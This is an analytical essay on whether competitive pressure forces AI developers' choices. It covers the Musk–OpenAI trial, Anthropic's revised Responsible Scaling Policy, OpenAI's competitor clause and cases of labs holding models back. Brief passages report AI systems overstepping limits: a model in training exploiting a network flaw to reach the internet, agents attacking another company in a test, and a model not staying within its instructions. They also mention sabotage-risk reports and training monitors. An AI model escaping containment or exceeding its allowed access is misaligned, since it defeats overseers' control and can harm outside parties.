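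The published extracts are also selective. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the full notes of the September 2017 call, he asks how to move from a non-profit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be a benefit corporation or an ordinary one. OpenAI exposed this misleading quotation, but it also chose which extracts to publish and left out parts of the journal. Most of what it published dates from 2017, while the decision that needs explaining came in March 2019. The most useful records would be from the year before that decision: a list of the donors OpenAI approached and what each offered, its budget for 2019, and its negotiations with Microsoft. The claim that OpenAI needed investors at that time would be much weaker if it had turned down $200 million from donors, and much stronger if it had asked everyone it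 could think of and received almost nothing.

### What the jury decided

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of stealing a charity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that in January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dismiss the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust. The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and the judge adopted it.

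The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the case, explains that the verdict form told them to skip the later questions once they had found a claim out of time. That depended on when the alleged harm occurred. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury therefore did not have to consider what OpenAI could have done in 2019.

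A verdict on the merits might not have answered that question either. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the court would have had to decide whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust, whether a later restructuring had violated it, and whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. OpenAI could have won by showing that it never promised to remain a non-profit, even if it had good alternatives, or lost because it had made a promise it could not afford to keep.

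Musk immediately said he would appeal. He could not do so automatically, because the case still includes competition-law claims that the court had set aside for a second phase. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends. Mondaq reported some time after 10 August that she had not done so and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. News coverage up to early October 2026 mentions no later filing. An appeal by Musk's company xAI, which has already reached the Ninth Circuit, is part of a separate trade secrets dispute.

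The competition claims are going ahead alongside court-ordered mediation. Musk and xAI object to restrictions on OpenAI's investors, the exclusive licence Microsoft received and OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing. If the parties don't settle, the evidence on those terms may reveal more about OpenAI's alternatives than the first trial did, because it could include other offers of capital and their conditions.

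## Safety promises tied to competitors, and developers that held back

Google and OpenAI were explaining past decisions. Developers also write their own safety rules in advance, and some of these depend on what competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for preventing catastrophes caused by AI, largely around this idea. OpenAI had published a shorter clause of the same kind in April 2025. A company that relies on such a rule will be making a claim about its competitors, so the evidence it has promised to produce matters.

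### The pause that Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, defining levels of AI capability and the safeguards that each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. One past version of the policy allowed the company to deploy or store a model if either the model's capabilities were still far enough below the next threshold, or they had passed it and the stronger safeguards were ready.

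In the first version of the promise, in 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version made this exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It said it would then also urge the US government to regulate.

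This exception was in a footnote, and many people seem to have thought the promise was unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but that people could easily get the impression it had bound itself to pause alone. He accepts some of the blame for that impression on Anthropic's behalf.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

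Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and contains no general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it promises to keep its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, but it only recommends that the industry adopt security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing models.

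Anthropic argues that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused to add safeguards while the others continued without any, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In an interview with TIME that month, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that making promises alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

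This is the race argument described earlier, including the premise that holding back changes nothing. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. So in February 2026 Anthropic was predicting that a reckless competitor might force it to act, not claiming that one already had. A prediction needs different evidence, such as how competitors had behaved when others slowed down.

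The reason Anthropic gave for not falling behind is also a moral one. If Colburn is right that moral reasons don't force anyone to act, Anthropic might be justified in carrying on to avoid losing its safety research, but that would not mean competition had left it no choice.

Anthropic also faced more immediate pressure from its own rules. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue their own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the rules replaced this threshold with a higher one and made a similar explanation a recommendation for the industry.

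The timing fits both Anthropic's view that parts of the old policy had become impractical and the suspicion that Anthropic was avoiding an obligation it would soon have had to meet. But Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the day of its announcement about the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which counts against that suspicion. Minutes from the months before the rewrite would help show which explanation is right if they included estimates of what Anthropic would have lost by keeping the old promises.

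### When Anthropic still has to wait

An appendix to version 3.0 ties some promises to what competitors do. The promises to delay apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI itself. The table compares these promises with the policy in force from October 2024.

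| What Anthropic can establish about competitors | From October 2024 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Required safeguards, or a pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All those with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it is safe | Required safeguards, or a pause | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
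| One is close and has weak safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell | Required safeguards, or a pause | Use its best judgement |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better than its own and that it could adopt at similar cost. It does not necessarily promise to delay a model while it does so.

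The last row matters most because a developer seldom knows much about its competitors' unreleased models. Under the old policy, Anthropic needed evidence that a competitor was careless before it could relax. Now it has to wait only if there is "clear evidence" that nobody is close behind, or "strong evidence" that everyone who is close is careful. In the court cases described earlier, whoever relied on a counterfactual had to support it. Version 3.0 nearly reverses this, because the claim that a competitor would go ahead anyway stands until somebody disproves it.

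The claim that a competitor will soon build a highly capable model is hard to disprove even when it is probably false. If three competitors each had an independent 20 percent chance of building one within six months, there would be about a 51 percent chance that none of them did. Anthropic could then hardly claim clear evidence that all three would fail.

Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or say how large a lead must be to count as "significant". If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stay as close as they were in February 2026, the promise to wait while in the lead may never apply.

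Anthropic has since stressed that it can pause in other cases too. It added this in version 3.1 in April, calling it a clarification. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it. Although this does not commit Anthropic to pausing, it means the company could never cite its own policy as the reason it had to go ahead.

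### A promise meant to change what others do

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the new policy. They still worry that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company took the danger seriously, and that it might have pushed others to act on the shared problem.

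Other critics make a stronger version of the objection, saying that the promise was meant to influence competitors and governments, so Anthropic could not treat their behaviour as fixed when deciding whether to keep it. This is an objection about cotenability. Anyone who argues that a pause would have been useless because competitors would have carried on assumes that the pause would not have affected them.

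Some evidence suggests that competitors do respond to Anthropic. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But publishing a document is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so companies that copied Anthropic's policy might not have copied a pause.

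Safety promises that depend on what competitors do can leave every developer waiting for another to act. Suppose laboratories A and B each promise to adopt strong safeguards once there is strong evidence that the other has done so. The promises help keep safeguards in place if both laboratories already have them, but if neither does, neither has to start. Somebody has to move first, and Anthropic's old policy at least committed it on paper to doing so.

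Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing the company's options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when required, but it believed it would then have lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Instead, it dropped the promise, explained why, and published more about its risks and plans. Williams and Freund prefer this to a commitment the company would not have honoured. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

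This defence depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep its word. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and a promise has little effect on the plans of competitors who don't believe it. But the same doubt weakens the claim that competition forced the change, because it suggests that Anthropic might not have paused anyway. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use the dropped promise as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

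Karnofsky has also said that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely. Williams and Freund answer that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should campaign for regulation harder than it had been.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sorts dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, into two levels. OpenAI has to have adequate safeguards for a "High" model before deploying it, and for a "Critical" one while still developing it. It may adjust its requirements if another leading developer develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI sets itself four conditions:

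1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked OpenAI's clause when it appeared. In some respects the clause is stricter than Anthropic's appendix. It applies only after a competitor has acted, so OpenAI can't lower its safeguards because of what a competitor might do. In *Nix* the Supreme Court relied on a search already under way rather than on speculation for much the same reason. OpenAI also promises to say publicly when it uses the clause.

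The condition about overall risk is the main limit on how far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards. Suppose a competitor's safeguards stop 40 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 percent. If OpenAI only had to stay ahead of its competitor, it could drop to 41 percent. Under the overall risk condition, it would also have to argue that letting through so many more requests added little to the danger. That would be true only if the people making them could easily use the other system, so OpenAI would be relying on a replacement claim about criminals instead of companies.

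OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. This is part of the ordinary review, and the four conditions do not apply to it. A competitor's carelessness could therefore make a safeguard look sufficient without any announcement.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI will keep the four conditions. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The announcement followed a test in July in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement by early December, so the conditions of April 2025 are the latest available. OpenAI said in that framework that it expected to update the text before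 any model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated its new model Astra Critical for hacking and still linked to the 2025 framework.

### Who checks the facts about competitors

Neither company names an outside body to verify what it says about its competitors. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. Version 3.0 requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to also approve if the decision relies heavily on "marginal risk analysis". Anthropic defines this as arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks unavoidably posed by others. The extra approval is useful because it subjects the replacement argument to closer scrutiny, but both bodies probably know little about competitors beyond what managers tell them.

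Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that a researcher would need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, released in April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review, and the choice of reviewers needs its approval. The reviewers could question Anthropic's reasoning about competitors, but they would have no right to inspect the competitors' models.

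OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI promises to share information showing that its safeguards are better than a competitor's, which would let outsiders check part of its claim. But in its ordinary review, the group judges a competitor's safeguards by whatever evidence is public, so a competitor might look careless only because it kept its safeguards secret.

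### Developers that held back

Anthropic's prediction about pauses was hard to test in February 2026, but several developers have since held something back. The table lists these cases with an older one, Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude. Google's long delay before releasing Bard is a similar case from the same period.

| Case | Pressure | What the developer withheld | For how long | What followed |
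|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 2022 | Rivals had chatbots but had not launched a popular one | Public release | About a year, until March 2023 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT first, and Anthropic later caught up |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Close competition with OpenAI and Google | General release, though selected organisations got access | No end date announced | Anthropic described a successor, Mythos 5, in June |
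| OpenAI's training, August 2026 | Close competition with Anthropic and Google | Training for deployment, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | The same | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | 11 days | OpenAI said the pause had a competitive cost |
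| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The same | A release planned for October | Still an example of a model held back in mid-November | OpenAI said its new requirements slow its releases |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Competition with several leading developers | Launch | Unclear | Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay when he questioned the need for an industry-wide slowdown |
| Anthropic's next models, late 2026 | Close competition with OpenAI and Google | The start of pretraining, the first main stage of training | Six weeks | Too recent to judge |

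In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, when a launch would make less difference than it would have earlier.

This case and Google's delay both count against the principle laboratory A's director seemed to rely on, which is that developers release finished models promptly even when no rival has released one. Anyone who says that another company would soon have launched something like ChatGPT has to explain why two of the most likely candidates were holding back.

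OpenAI's pauses are better evidence about restraint under competition, because its rivals were already selling comparable models. In August it suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it meant to deploy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also put its largest planned training run on hold, and that many projects involving Astra or hacking would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing those runs need.

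The September pause began after a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The leading developers can be less than two weeks apart, so such a pause could decide who releases a better model first. OpenAI later said it had used the time to work on safety and security. This is modest evidence, at least for short pauses, against Anthropic's fear that a developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

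In late September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as an example of holding back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. But customers might not want a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have been protecting its product as well as the public, in which case competition also gave it some reason to hold the model back.

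ETV Bharat reported the Muse delay in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta can pay for a delay with its advertising revenue, so its decision is weak evidence of what a start-up could afford.

### Models disabled after a government order

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models after an order from the US government. This is closer to what most people mean by being forced, and it does not belong among the restraint cases because the company did not simply choose to withhold the models. An investigator can read the order to see who required what and by when, but pressure from competitors leaves no such document.

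A claim of legal compulsion still has to be checked against the order's terms. If a government orders a company to withdraw a model, the company can refuse only by breaking the law, at least until a court intervenes. If the government orders it only to limit who may use the model, and the company disables the model for everyone because that is easier, the wider shutdown is the company's own decision. The Flick tribunal likewise separated what the state had demanded from what the managers had added.

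A government order is also evidence of what a company can survive. Companies tend to delay voluntarily when they can afford to, but governments don't usually time their orders to suit a company's finances. If a developer loses a model at a bad time and stays in business, that is stronger evidence than a voluntary delay against later claims that a similar delay would have ruined it. The loss may still be easier to bear if competitors face the same order or customers expect the model to return.

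### Limits of these cases

None of the cases matches laboratory A closely. In 2022 Anthropic was a young company that depended on investors, as A does, but no competitor had yet launched a popular chatbot. By 2026 competition was intense, but Anthropic and OpenAI had become large businesses, and Meta had long been one. A struggling developer that held back under the same pressure as A would be much better evidence, though if it failed as a result, it might never appear in a table like this.

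Several of the delays were also partial. Selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic kept some of the benefits of releasing it. OpenAI kept selling its existing models while it stopped training new ones. These cases suggest that a developer often has options between a full release and none, which is enough to refute a claim that it had to release to everyone at once. They don't show that it could have released nothing.

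Most of the delays lasted weeks and happened within the past few months. A company that loses customers during an 11-day pause may not notice until contracts come up for renewal. Surviving a pause of 11 days also doesn't show that a developer could survive one of six months.

Companies also have a reason to describe a delay as restraint when a model isn't finished, because being careful sounds better than being behind. OpenAI had another reason to stop, since its own agents had attacked another company and it could expect trouble with customers and regulators if this happened again. Anthropic's six-week delay may be a clearer example of restraint, because the company said it decided on the delay independently of any safety incident. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the planning documents that would confirm it are private.

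Even with these limits, the cases count against the broad claim that competition leaves leading developers no choice about when to train or release a model. They are weaker evidence against the replacement claim, because OpenAI's competitors were free to release comparable models while it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with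 both, posted "Dario is right", while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced.

Altman's pledge is a small example of what critics of version 3.0 had in mind. One company made a promise on its own, and a competitor promised to match it. The step was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, and a pledge does not mean that an evaluator is already at work, but it suggests that the two companies respond to each other's restraint as well as to each other's speed.

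People who call for a coordinated slowdown concede that developers could hold back under some conditions. They can still say that no company could hold back alone for long, but they can no longer say that rapid progress is inevitable whatever anyone does, because they are proposing ways to slow it. Each company's earlier argument then becomes a claim about what its competitors would accept, and one way to test that claim is to ask them. A company could also support coordination because it expects the talks to fail, so what it gives up in the meantime is better evidence of its intentions than the essay or the reply.

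The most recent exchange came at the start of December. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They did so hours after Amodei had presented ideas for laws on the pace of the most advanced AI. Under OpenAI's plan, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed each agreed limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce them or what part governments would play.

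OpenAI wants competition to continue because it thinks competition gives users more choice and keeps power from becoming concentrated. It argues that common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without penalising those that take more precautions. It gave its own pause as an example of a sacrifice it had made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The same lack of knowledge makes Anthropic's appendix hard to apply.

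Common limits would require a common measure. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of *N* pieces a total probability *P*, its perplexity is

*P*^(−1/*N*),

and a lower figure means better prediction. The figure depends on how the developer divides the text. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 2^300. If one developer divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 150, their models score 8 and 4, although they predicted the passage equally well.

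Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores to help establish a shared measure. The scores come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, so a competitor deciding whether to wait for OpenAI would have to trust the scores it reports.
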